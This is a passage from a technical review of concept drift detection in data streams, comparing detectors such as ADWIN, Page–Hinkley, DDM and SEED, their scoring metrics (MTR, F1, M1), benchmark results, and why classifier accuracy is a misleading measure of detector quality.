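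$$\frac{\eta\,\tau\sigma^2 T}{2-\eta} + \frac{W}{\eta^2}.$$

$W$ is the sum of the squared movements of the target, and $\tau$ is 1 for independent noise and larger for noise that persists. If neighbouring noise values have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically with distance, $\tau$ is 3 and the error with the best step roughly doubles. Khodadadian also proves that, over a range of drift speeds, no estimator can achieve an error of smaller order, even if it sees the whole stream in advance. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 8,000, so they establish how the error grows but constrain its size only loosely.

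### Choosing the memory without knowing the drift

These methods depend on the speed of drift, but the people running them rarely know it. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, use the data to choose the window.

1. Start with a window of $r = 1$ observation.
2. For every rule in the class, compare its error rate on the latest $r$ observations with its error rate on the latest $2r$, and find the largest difference.
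3. If chance could explain that difference, double $r$ and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop and train on the latest $r$ observations.

With high probability, the learner's error is provably within a constant factor of the best guarantee available to a learner that knows the drift. If there is no drift, the learner uses about as much data as it has and loses almost nothing. It can even do better than a learner that knows only the drift per step. For example, if the labels in two small regions keep flipping back and forth, the data change at every step but never move far from where they were, so old data remain useful and the learner keeps a long window.

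The theorem requires independent observations, and step 2 is computationally hard for many classes of rules. The constants also make the method slow to react. Even if it only monitors the spam filter's error rate, the published threshold, with a 5% chance of failure, would not shorten the window until about 120,000 predictions after the rate rises from 20% to 30%. A practical version would need a lower threshold.

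*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) also uses a test to decide whether to pool older data with new data. Like ADWIN, such a rule is in effect a drift detector, so it still requires choosing a threshold.

Khodadadian avoids testing for drift by running several trackers with different step sizes and combining their estimates, giving more weight to those that have been more accurate. The total squared error is at most that of the best tracker plus a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of trackers. The method needs extra unbiased observations of the target to compare the trackers, and it is guaranteed only to do about as well as the best constant step size, which may be a poor choice.

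### Abrupt, gradual and absent drift

A calculation shows when each approach does better. Suppose two learners track the mean of independent observations with a standard deviation of 1 for 10,000 steps. The mean stays constant, rises evenly by 1 in total, or jumps by 1 halfway through. One learner uses a constant step size and starts at the right value. The other averages all observations since its last reset. It resets 18 observations after the jump, which is the first-order approximation of the detection delay for an ARL of 10,000. During the slow rise, it resets at the best possible intervals, which divide the stream into six equal parts.

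| Total squared error | No drift | Slow rise | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant step of 0.0034 | 17 | 25 | 160 |
| Constant step of 0.01 | 50 | 51 | 100 |
| Average with resets | 10 | 71 | 36 |

The best constant step is 0.0034 for the slow rise and 0.01 for the jump. With these steps, continuous adaptation has about a third of the resetting learner's error during the slow rise but about three times its error after the jump. Without drift, a constant step keeps adding noise for as long as the stream runs. The table leaves out false alarms, each of which would add at most about 8 to the error in the first column.

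*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (Read, 2018) argues that learners should usually carry their knowledge over into the new concept. A reset removes the bias caused by outdated data, but the new model has seen few examples and so has higher variance. Adding models to an ensemble reduces the variance, but a long drift then requires both frequent resets and ever larger ensembles. The argument is strongest for drift in small steps, since after a complete change there may be little worth carrying over.

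Dasari also ran the experiments on limited retraining budgets using linear classifiers that updated after every label. Continuous updating affected accuracy much more than the retraining rule did. The table gives average accuracy after the drift.

| Data | Updated after every label, never retrained | Retrained on a schedule only | Retrained on ADWIN alarms only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 77.4% | 65.8% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
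| LUFlow, network intrusions | 96.0% | 84.4% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| LendingClub, loan defaults | 71.5% | 70.4% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

Adding retraining to the continuously updated models changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points. On the loan data, scheduled retraining lowered it slightly, to 70.2%, because each new model learned from a small set of recent examples.

The setup of the comparison favours continuous updating. Labels arrived immediately, and the updated models learned from every one, while the others had at most 20 chances to learn. A simple linear model also needs few examples to adapt. The results don't show that a large neural network could do without retraining, or that continuous updates would do as well with noisy or late labels.

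### Updating continuously and resetting on an alarm

Many learners combine both approaches. In an *adaptive random forest*, a group of decision trees votes on each prediction. Each tree keeps learning from new labels and has its own ADWIN detector. When the detector gives a warning, the forest starts growing a replacement tree in the background, which takes over if the detector confirms the drift. The other trees continue to vote, so a false alarm leads to replacing one tree instead of the whole model.

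In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) replayed artificial streams with an abrupt drift and switched off parts of such a forest to measure how much each contributed to its recovery. Ordinary updates to the existing trees removed 98.6% of the excess errors, and replacing trees removed about 1.3%. After the most severe drift, the forest recovered to about 98.5% accuracy, while a non-adaptive forest stayed at about 74.5%.

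Fast recovery can hide drift from anyone monitoring the model's errors. Minato and colleagues ran a separate CUSUM detector on the forest's errors. The detector's total climbs while the errors last, but it falls back if the forest recovers before the total reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 25, the detector missed every drift that raised the error rate by less than 11 points. It found 92% of drifts of about 33 points but only 4% of drifts of 50 points, because the forest adapted quickly to the largest drifts. Dasari's results fit this pattern. With continuous updates, ADWIN triggered only about one retraining per stream, even after abrupt drifts.

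The forest's own false alarms also cause errors. When the data were not changing, it still replaced a tree about once every 170 observations, and each new tree made more errors at first. On one real stream with a single gradual drift, a Page–Hinkley detector raised 86 alarms when it monitored the forest, compared with 7 when it monitored a single tree that did not adapt.

A lower threshold can catch the short burst of errors, but it must still be high enough to avoid false alarms. For rises of 20 to 40 points, Minato and colleagues found that a threshold of up to about 22 met both requirements. For rises below 12 points, no threshold did. A detector that compares recent windows is less likely to miss the burst. On simulated financial series, ADWIN found 1,063 of 1,080 drifts in the forest's errors when it checked after every observation, and Page–Hinkley found none. An owner who needs to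 know about drifts could also keep a non-adaptive copy of the model for monitoring, which would mean running two models.

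## What do comparative tests of detectors show?

Many studies have compared drift detectors, and their rankings often disagree. Page–Hinkley was one of the best detectors in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) and one of the worst in the 2026 benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues. The two studies used different streams, rules for scoring alarms, classifiers for the detectors to monitor and methods for choosing thresholds. Any of these differences can change which detector ranks first.

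### Scores for alarms

Most scores depend on the longest acceptable delay, $\delta_{\max}$. An alarm within that delay is a true positive (TP), an alarm at any other time is a false positive (FP), and a missed drift is a false negative (FN). Three averages are in wide use:

- *Mean time between false alarms* (MTFA) is the average gap between one false alarm and the next.
- *Mean time to detection* (MTD) is the average delay for the drifts that the detector found.
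- *Missed detection rate* (MDR) is the share of drifts that it missed.

The *mean time ratio* combines them, and a higher value is better:

$$\mathrm{MTR} = \frac{\mathrm{MTFA}}{\mathrm{MTD}}\,(1-\mathrm{MDR}).$$

The *F1 score* uses counts instead of times. It is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall*, the share of drifts that the detector found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}.$$

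F1 leaves out true negatives, the moments when a detector correctly raised no alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that these cannot be counted properly, because a stream has endlessly many moments without drift. If every observation with neither drift nor an alarm counted as a success, a detector that raised a false alarm every thousand observations would be right 99.9% of the time, and nearly all detectors would look excellent.

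Detectors often raise several alarms for the same drift, and researchers have counted the extra ones in different ways. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, treat the first alarm in the window after a drift as the detection. Any later alarm in that window is a *repeated alarm*, which counts neither for nor against the detector. Their score is

$$M_1 = (1-\mathrm{MDR})\,(1-q)\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{MTD}}{\delta_{\max}}\right),$$

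where $q$ is the share of alarms that are false, leaving out the repeated ones. $M_1$ lies between 0 and 1, and a perfect detector with no delay scores 1. They call $q$ the false alarm rate, but it is different from $1/\mathrm{ARL}$, because $q$ also depends on how often drifts occur.

### The same alarms under two deadlines

Suppose a stream drifts at observations 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000, and a detector raises alarms at 20,300, 20,900, 33,000, 40,800, 52,000, 63,000 and 80,500. With a deadline of 1,000 observations, the detector has found three of the four drifts, with delays of 300, 800 and 500. The alarm at 20,900 is a repeated one, and three of the other six alarms are false. The gaps between the false alarms are 19,000 and 11,000. This gives

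$$M_1 = \frac{3}{4}\times\frac{3}{6}\times\left(1-\frac{533}{1{,}000}\right) = 0.175, \qquad \mathrm{MTR} = \frac{15{,}000}{533}\times\frac{3}{4} \approx 21.$$

If the deadline is 4,000 observations, the alarm at 63,000 becomes a late detection of the third drift.

| | Deadline of 1,000 | Deadline of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts found | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms | 3 | 2 |
| MTD | 533 | 1,150 |
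| MTFA | 15,000 | 19,000 |
| $M_1$ | 0.175 | 0.475 |
| MTR | about 21 | about 16.5 |

The detector's output is the same in both columns, yet $M_1$ nearly triples while MTR falls by a fifth. The longer deadline removes a miss and a false alarm, which improves both scores, but it also includes a delay of 3,000 in the average. MTR falls because it divides by that average. $M_1$ rises because it compares the average with the deadline, which has grown faster than the average.

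MTR also depends on when false alarms occur. If the false alarm at 52,000 had come at 33,100 instead, the detector would still have two false alarms under the longer deadline, but MTFA would fall from 19,000 to 100 and MTR from 16.5 to 0.09. Without that false alarm, the detector would be better and $M_1$ would rise to 0.57, but MTR would be undefined because there would be no gap to measure. $M_1$, however, cannot score a stream without drift, so on such a stream it cannot distinguish a detector that never raises an alarm from one that raises an alarm every minute.

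Some scores don't use a deadline. D1 is the average distance from each alarm to the nearest drift, here about 2,930 observations, and D2 is the average distance from each drift to the nearest alarm, here 1,150. They have to be read together, because a detector that raises alarms constantly has a D2 close to zero. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* compares these and six other scores on 20,000 pairs of randomly drawn drift dates and alarm dates. The strongest correlations between scores were only about 0.5 in absolute value, so a good result on one score doesn't reliably predict a good result on another, at least when alarms come at random.

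### An early comparison of alarm quality

Earlier comparisons mostly covered detectors that monitor errors. Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, compared five of these with detectors that monitor only the inputs. They trained each classifier only once and checked for drift in successive batches of data. They used SEA and two artificial streams of loan applications, with ten random versions of each.

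On abrupt drifts, ADWIN found every change in the right batch and gave no false alarms, while DDM and EDDM missed every change. On gradual drifts whose transition took 10,000 observations or more, the error-based detectors flagged up to 100% of the batches that supposedly had no drift. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because MOA, the software that generated the streams, centres a gradual transition on its nominal date. If the researchers dated the drift by that midpoint, observations from the new distribution were already arriving in the supposedly drift-free batches. The input-based detectors had steadier false alarm rates but were slower to detect drift.

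The false alarm figures are based on little data, because each artificial stream had only two batches before the drift. A detector that gives a false alarm in 10% of batches without drift has a 12% chance of giving none in twenty such batches. The test on real flight delays, where weekend flights behaved differently from weekday flights, has the same problem. ADWIN with a naive Bayes classifier did best there, with a false positive rate of 50%, meaning it raised a false alarm on one of two days.

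When one class in the artificial streams was twice as common as the other, ADWIN still gave no false alarms but detected the drift many batches late, and HDDM-W flagged every batch.

### Fourteen detectors on altered real data

Artificial streams have drifts at known times but are simpler than real ones. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore injected drifts into seven real datasets, including electricity prices, forest cover and gas-sensor readings.

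1. Shuffle the data, to remove any drift that is already there.
2. Pick a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through the stream.
3. Alter the data from that point on. For a gradual drift, alter a growing share of observations over the next 500 to 2,500.
4. Run the detector while a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, predicts each label and then learns from it.

The researchers used four alterations. A *label swap* gives the examples of one class the label of another. A *feature permutation* reorders the input columns. A *class prior* drift drops some examples of one class. *Feature filtering* drops every example in which one feature is above its median, which is virtual drift because the remaining inputs keep their labels. The deadline was 500 to 2,500 observations, depending on the dataset. They ran 50 trials for each combination of dataset and drift.

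To choose a detector's settings for one dataset, the researchers tried 30 random settings on the other six datasets and took the one with the best F1 score. This avoids tuning a detector on the data used to test it.

The table gives average ranks among the 14 detectors, where 1 is best. Each cell shows the rank for abrupt drift, then the rank for gradual drift. STEPD compares a classifier's recent accuracy with its earlier accuracy. ABCD uses an adaptive window and can monitor either the errors or, in the version called ABCD(X), the inputs. STUDD needs no true labels because it monitors how well a second model imitates the first.

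| Detector | Label swap | Feature permutation | Class prior | Feature filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 1.1, 1.9 | 2.7, 2.7 | 3.9, 5.0 | 4.4, 5.9 |
| STEPD | 2.4, 2.0 | 3.7, 2.8 | 4.3, 5.2 | 3.4, 5.4 |
| ABCD | 3.6, 5.1 | 3.9, 4.1 | 8.0, 9.8 | 8.1, 11.7 |
| ADWIN | 7.1, 7.9 | 7.6, 11.2 | 4.1, 6.8 | 4.1, 6.0 |
| Page–Hinkley | 10.1, 11.1 | 12.9, 12.4 | 11.6, 9.7 | 13.1, 10.9 |
| ABCD(X), no labels | 13.1, 13.1 | 1.0, 3.3 | 13.1, 13.0 | 12.7, 13.0 |
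| STUDD, no labels | 9.6, 8.1 | 6.8, 7.6 | 9.9, 7.1 | 6.4, 4.2 |

SEED and STEPD were the most consistent detectors. ABCD(X) came first on abrupt feature permutations, with an F1 of 0.98, but scored zero on label swaps, which do not change the inputs. Gradual drifts were harder than abrupt ones for most detectors.

#### How good the scores were

Most of the scores were low, which the ranks don't show. On abrupt label swaps, SEED's F1 was 0.37 and STEPD's was 0.33. For comparison, a procedure that ignores the data and raises alarms at a steady, high rate always has an alarm inside the detection window, so its recall is 100% and its precision is the share of the stream that falls inside such windows. With the benchmark's stream lengths and deadlines, that share averages about 5.5% for abrupt drifts, which gives an F1 of about 0.10. DDM (0.09), Page–Hinkley (0.09) and CUSUM (0.10) did no better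 than this on abrupt label swaps.

For gradual drifts the window is twice as long, so the same procedure would have a precision of about 11%. On gradual feature filtering, no detector had a higher average precision. The detector with the best average rank was GMA, a moving-average method that found every drift but had a precision of 7%. The counting rule helped GMA because every alarm inside the window counts as a true positive. Under the rule of Iovine and colleagues, the alarms inside a window would count as one detection, while each false alarm would still count separately.

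Low precision also results from the test design. Each trial has one drift in as many as 100,000 observations, so even a detector with an ARL of 10,000 would give about ten false alarms for every correct one. For feature filtering, F1 counts the lack of an alarm as a miss, even though the change may not harm the classifier, in which case an error-based detector is right not to raise one.

#### False alarms and tuning

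Cerqueira and colleagues also plotted each detector's average F1 rank against its average rank for false alarms. SEED had the best F1 rank and a middling rank for false alarms, with STEPD close behind. ABCD gave the fewest false alarms of the detectors with competitive F1 scores, so it may be suitable when retraining is expensive, but it took more computing time than most of the others.

Tuning raised the median F1 of most detectors, though not SEED's, and accounted for much of STEPD's success. This helps reconcile the benchmark with *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, in which STEPD was among the detectors with the most false alarms on unchanging data.

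Page–Hinkley did badly with and without tuning, and Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that its limitations are fundamental. The tuning is weak evidence for this, because the search covered alarm thresholds from 30 upwards and half of its values for a forgetting factor were 0.9 or lower. The benchmark's software is built on MOA, where this factor shrinks the running sum at each step. With a factor of 0.9 or lower and less than 1 added per step, the sum cannot pass 10, so no alarm is possible at any threshold in the search. The earlier calculation for the spam filter, which assumed no forgetting, gave a suitable threshold of about 10, below the range searched.

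#### What the benchmark left out

Labels arrived immediately after each prediction, each trial had a single drift, and no test had injected noise. Shuffling also removed the dependence between neighbouring observations. Prati and de Faria, whose thresholds from shuffled data gave so many alarms on streams in their original order, also tried setting thresholds on data in that order. The false alarms went away, but the detectors then found almost none of the drifts that the researchers had added. A detector's rank on shuffled data may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on a stream like the electricity prices, in which errors cluster strongly.

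### The classifier behind the errors

An error-based detector monitors only a classifier's mistakes, so its results depend on the classifier. Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the label-swap test on the electricity data with other classifiers, and the table gives F1 scores for four of them. OzaBoost combines several models, each trained more heavily on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

| Detector | Hoeffding tree | Naive Bayes | Adaptive random forest | OzaBoost |
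|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| STEPD | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| HDDM-W | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| ADWIN | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

The researchers conclude that the classifier hardly affects the ranking. This is roughly true of SEED and STEPD, which stay near the top, but Page–Hinkley rises from last or nearly last to a tie with STEPD. Its poor result in the main benchmark therefore depends at least partly on the Hoeffding tree.

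Iovine and colleagues show the same effect with MTR. They ran three detectors on one artificial stream with gradual drifts and changed only the classifier. The third classifier, a Hoeffding adaptive tree, replaces its own branches when they start to make more errors.

| Classifier | Detector | MTFA | MTD | MDR | MTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 0.4 | 10.4 |
| | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 0.6 | 14.2 |
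| | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 0.7 | **29.6** |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 0.4 | **40.4** |
| | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 0.3 | **22.9** |
| | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 0.8 | 14.4 |

DDM ranks first with naive Bayes, second with the adaptive tree and last with the Hoeffding tree. It raises false alarms about 170 times as often with the Hoeffding tree as with naive Bayes. It ranked first with naive Bayes because its false alarms were rare, even though it missed 70% of the drifts.

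Differences this large make other contradictory results less puzzling. DDM had some of the lowest false alarm counts in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, but in *What Changed?* it raised alarms in 80% of the runs without drift. In tests by Minato and colleagues, Page–Hinkley found none of the 1,080 drifts when monitoring an adaptive random forest, but 932 when monitoring a single Hoeffding tree. EDDM found none with the forest and 882 with the tree.

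#### A common classifier for all detectors

To compare detectors on equal terms, Iovine and colleagues gave them all the same simple classifier, the *Sliding Heatmap*. It divides the inputs into a grid, counts the labels in each cell over the last $W$ observations, and predicts the most common label in the new input's cell. Once $W$ observations have passed since an abrupt drift, the counts contain no data from the old concept, so $W$ is a natural choice for the deadline.

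They tested ten detectors with default settings on 16 datasets, some artificial and some from a collection of real insect-sensor recordings with documented changes. For each dataset, they averaged $M_1$ over nine versions of the classifier with different window sizes and grids.

No detector was best at everything. ADWIN ranked first for the share of drifts found. ADWIN, CUSUM, the HDDM methods and SEED were among the fastest, but ADWIN and SEED were also among the detectors more prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM gave few false alarms but reacted slowly. SEED's scores varied little across the nine versions of the classifier, while DDM's varied a lot. As in the benchmark of Cerqueira and colleagues, gradual drifts were generally harder to detect.

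Testing every detector with the same classifier makes the comparison fairer, but the results may not hold for other classifiers. The Sliding Heatmap forgets old data on its own, so its errors rise after a drift and then subside, which puts slow detectors at a disadvantage for the reason Minato and colleagues identified. It was also less accurate than a nearest-neighbour classifier on all eight insect datasets. The researchers acknowledge that using default settings is another limitation, because these settings allow each detector a different false alarm rate.

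### Comparing detectors at the same false alarm rate

The standard approach in change detection theory is to fix the ARL first and then compare delays. Comparisons of drift detectors seldom do this, so a detector that looks fast may just have a low threshold. EDDM is the clearest example. In *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, it had the shortest delay of any detector and the second-highest recall, but it raised so many alarms that its precision rounded to 0%. On the paper's streams without drift, only three detectors raised no alarms.

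*What Changed?* compares detectors at matched false alarm rates, using streams of 20,000 observations in which any change occurs halfway through. Of the four kinds of stream, two have real drift, one has virtual drift and one has none, with ten random versions of each. The error-based detectors monitor a logistic regression model that learns continuously. The table shows results with default settings. The last row is the paper's own detector, which compares a recent window of labelled data with an older one and reports whether the inputs or the labelling rule has changed.

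| Detector | Runs with false alarms | Drifts missed | Delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% in SEA | 56 to 5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21 to 660 |
| EDDM | 100% | not scored | not scored |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90 to 690 |
| The paper's detector | 0% | 0% | 500 to 1,650 |

With these default settings, Page–Hinkley missed few drifts and had short delays, but the short delays depended on a threshold low enough to give false alarms. When tuned to give no false alarms, it missed every drift in SEA, and DDM and EDDM gave false alarms at every setting.

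The drifts in SEA are hard to detect because they raise the error rate only moderately. In this test the logistic model was probably also adapting to them as they happened, which would have shortened the period of raised error. Cerqueira and colleagues got similar results on abrupt drifts in SEA with the Hoeffding tree. Page–Hinkley and DDM had an F1 of 0.00 and ADWIN 0.04, while SEED reached 0.46 and STEPD 0.49. *What Changed?* did not include SEED or STEPD, so its results don't show whether the best error-based detectors would also fail at a matched rate.

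The comparison is small, and its author designed the winning detector. No false alarms in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9% per run. Matching detectors on false alarms can also be unreliable. In the author's reimplementation of WATCH, a rival method, a threshold that gave no false alarms on one set of unchanging streams gave alarms on two of five new ones. Requiring no false alarms in a few runs is a much looser standard than a known average run length (ARL), and estimating a long ARL takes far more data than ten short streams.

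### Tests that vary the noise

Very few comparisons vary the amount of noise. Cerqueira and colleagues list noise injection among the cases they did not cover, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, which compared 15 methods in June 2026, used artificial streams without noise. Only three of the comparisons described so far or later in this section vary the share of wrong labels, and none of them measures delay at a fixed false alarm rate.

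In Wang's test of NTDDM, described earlier, detectors failed more often as the noise grew. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, however, found that 10% and 20% noise did not noticeably change their detectors' delays or false alarms, though they did not print the figures. They attribute this to the noise being the same before and after the drift.

As explained earlier, steady noise need not cause false alarms, but it should slow detection. The delays probably stayed the same because the researchers measured them in whole batches. A detector could need three times as many observations and still have a delay of zero if it raised its alarm within the first batch after the drift. The researchers had also dropped every detector that missed a drift in the clean streams, so the ones most likely to suffer from noise were not in the test.

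The third is by Fleckenstein, Kauschke and Fürnkranz (2018), in *Beta Distribution Drift Detection for Adaptive Classifiers*. Their detector keeps a probability distribution for the classifier's error rate and raises an alarm when a new batch's error rate falls outside the distribution's plausible range. They ran it on SEA with three levels of label noise, using a naive Bayes classifier, and reported the classifier's average accuracy over 50 runs.

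| Labels flipped | No detector | DDM | EDDM | Their detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 84.9% | 86.4% | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| 20% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 77.5% |

Detectors help less as noise grows. DDM adds 2.8 points of accuracy with clean labels but 0.4 points with 20% noise, where EDDM is slightly less accurate than using no detector. Part of the drop occurs because wrong labels shrink the measured gain in accuracy, just as they shrink a rise in the error rate. With 20% noise, an unchanged gain would appear only 60% as large. After correcting for this, DDM's gain still falls from 2.8 points to about 0.7, and the gain from the study's own detector falls from 3.6 to about 2.0. The rest of the loss must come from later or missed detections, false alarms, or new models that learn more slowly from noisy labels, and accuracy alone cannot separate these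 causes.

Errors not caused by wrong labels can make a detector less reliable in the same way. Minato and colleagues tested KSWIN, which uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the latest errors with a sample of older ones. On the financial series, where the classifier made no errors before the drift, KSWIN found every drift about 14 observations after it began, with a perfect F1 score. On streams where the classifier made some errors even without drift, KSWIN gave eight or nine false alarms per thousand observations at every setting tried, and it found 71% of the drifts, compared with 93% for CUSUM and 89% for ADWIN.

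## Why can a detector with more false alarms give better accuracy?

Drift dates in real streams are unknown, so researchers often score detectors indirectly. They attach each detector to a classifier, reset the classifier at every alarm, and rank the detectors by the resulting accuracy. Bifet (2017) argued against this practice in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress*, because a rule that detects nothing can also raise accuracy.

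### Resets on a timer

Bifet's rule resets the classifier each time a fixed number of observations has passed, regardless of the data. According to Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, the rule gave the highest accuracy in Bifet's tests on two popular real streams. In one, the New South Wales electricity data, the classifier predicts whether the price will go up or down. In the other, Forest Covertype, it predicts which of seven forest types covers each of 581,012 patches of land in Colorado.

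Pesaranghader and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a reset every 100 observations. The table gives their results for a naive Bayes classifier, which learned from every label between resets.

| Rule for resetting | Electricity: resets | Electricity: accuracy | Covertype: resets | Covertype: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 73.4% | 0 | 60.5% |
| Page–Hinkley | 10 | 78.0% | 117 | 80.1% |
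| CUSUM | 28 | 79.2% | 286 | 81.6% |
| ADWIN | 88 | 81.0% | 1,151 | 83.2% |
| DDM | 143 | 81.2% | 4,634 | 88.0% |
| HDDM-A | 211 | 84.9% | 3,284 | 87.4% |
| Every 100 observations | 453 | 84.8% | 5,810 | 87.7% |

Accuracy mostly rises with the number of resets, and the timer comes within half a percentage point of the best detector on both streams. When Pesaranghader and colleagues loosened their own detector's threshold, its alarms on the electricity data rose from 126 to 265 and the accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.6%. The timer did less well with a Hoeffding tree on the electricity data, where it reached 84.3% and HDDM-A reached 85.7%.

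### Streams whose labels repeat

Bifet attributes the better accuracy to dependence between neighbouring observations. An electricity price that is rising now will probably still be rising in half an hour. The Covertype records are ordered by location, so consecutive records often come from nearby parts of the forest. A classifier that has just reset has seen only a few labels, nearly all the same, so it mostly predicts that label again. This is a good guess on such a stream, even if the distribution has not changed.

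Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, had already isolated the effect with a classifier that ignored the inputs and predicted the most common label since its last reset. Random alarms triggered the resets. With no alarms, the classifier always predicted "down" and was right 58% of the time. With an alarm after every observation, it always repeated the last label and was right 85% of the time. In between, more alarms gave higher accuracy. If the labels had been independent, repeating the last one would have been right only 51% of the time.

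False alarms can improve accuracy even without drift. Suppose two labels are equally common and each label always has an 85% chance of repeating the one before it. A model that ignores the inputs and predicts from its whole history gets 50% of its predictions right. It would get 76% right by predicting the majority of the last three labels, and 85% by repeating the last label.

Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, call the rule that repeats the last label the *persistent classifier*. Its accuracy is

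$$p_{\text{per}} = \sum_i P(i)\,P(i \mid i),$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of label $i$ and $P(i \mid i)$ is the chance that $i$ follows itself. They prove that, when labels tend to repeat, a classifier that predicts the most common label in its training data approaches this accuracy as the training data shrink to one observation. They also propose a score that measures a classifier's accuracy $p$ against this baseline:

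$$\kappa_{\text{per}} = \frac{p - p_{\text{per}}}{1 - p_{\text{per}}}.$$

A perfect classifier has a $\kappa_{\text{per}}$ of 1, and one that is only as accurate as repeating the last label has a $\kappa_{\text{per}}$ of 0. On the electricity data, *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives an accuracy of 85.33% for the last-label rule and 81.23% for naive Bayes with DDM, which makes $\kappa_{\text{per}}$ about $-0.28$ for the latter. Žliobaitė and colleagues collected 18 published accuracies on these data, and only six were higher than the last-label baseline.

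The order of the records alone can create the effect. In a dataset of poker hands, predicting that each hand has the same label as the previous one is right 43% of the time in the original file, as expected if the hands were independent. In the version that comes with the MOA software, it is right 75% of the time. Pesaranghader and colleagues used the MOA version, and the timer again had higher accuracy than every detector at its default settings.

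### Alarms at random

In *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (May 2026), Joanna Komorniczak studied the link between alarms and accuracy on artificial streams with known drift times. The main experiment used 500 streams, each with 500 batches of 200 observations and between 3 and 25 abrupt drifts. The simulated detector raised alarms at random, with a probability per batch that matched the frequency of drifts. Five kinds of classifier, from naive Bayes to a small neural network, learned from the first batch and then did not change until an alarm, when a newly trained model replaced them.

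Accuracy was higher when the alarms missed fewer drifts, and this was the strongest relationship in the experiment. But accuracy was also higher when false alarms were more frequent and when alarms were farther from the nearest drift. The pattern was the same for all five classifiers.

This happens largely because a frozen model that has missed a drift stays wrong until an alarm replaces it, and an alarm too late to count as a detection repairs the model just as well. If a drift comes every 20 batches and each batch has a 5% chance of an alarm, regardless of drift, the model is out of date for 64% of the batches. Doubling the alarm rate lowers this to 44%, even though the extra alarms are also unrelated to the drifts. An alarm while the model is still up to date does little harm if the new model learns from one batch, as the first one did, because it is then on average as good as the model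 it replaces.

The experiment therefore shows that accuracy is a poor measure of a detector, but not that false alarms help learners in general. A reset can do much more harm to a model that has learned from 50,000 observations than to one that has learned from 200. The result also depends on the stream. With two of the seven stream generators that Komorniczak tried, drift hardly changed the accuracy, and accuracy was almost unrelated to alarm quality.

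### When extra resets lower accuracy

Pesaranghader and colleagues also found the opposite effect, with more false alarms and lower accuracy, using the same software and classifiers. In the artificial stream LED, the classifier reads a digit from a seven-segment display, with 10% label noise and three gradual drifts in 100,000 observations. The observations are independent, so the last label doesn't help predict the next. With a Hoeffding tree, accuracy was 72.3% with ADWIN, which raised about 475 false alarms (one for every 210 observations), and 89.6% with CUSUM, which raised none.

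False alarms account for nearly all of that gap, because missing drifts lowers accuracy only slightly on this stream. EDDM missed more than two of the three drifts on average and still reached 88.3% accuracy. Each of ADWIN's false alarms therefore added roughly 36 errors.

False alarms can also cause more false alarms. *Use of Ensembles of Fourier Spectra in Capturing Recurrent Concepts* (2015) describes how a needless reset leaves an undertrained classifier, whose unsteady accuracy sets off the detector again. The paper's learner stores old classifiers in case their concepts return, so false alarms also fill its store with poor models. Replacing ADWIN with a detector that had similar sensitivity but fewer false alarms raised accuracy by 3.4% over a whole dataset.

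### What decides whether extra resets pay

Gower-Winter and colleagues ran the timer on 11 real streams. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for six of them. The classifiers learned from every label, and the timer reset them every 60 observations, or every 32 on Luxembourg.

| Stream | Repeat last label | Naive Bayes, never reset | Naive Bayes, DDM | Naive Bayes, timer | Hoeffding tree, never reset | Hoeffding tree, DDM | Hoeffding tree, timer |
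|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 84.8 | 76.3 | 82.4 | 86.3 | 80.2 | 86.1 | 86.0 |
| Forest Covertype | 91.4 | 56.6 | 79.3 | 81.5 | 79.7 | 85.3 | 87.3 |
| Insects, abrupt drift | 25.0 | 53.6 | 61.2 | 54.2 | 54.9 | 60.5 | 40.0 |
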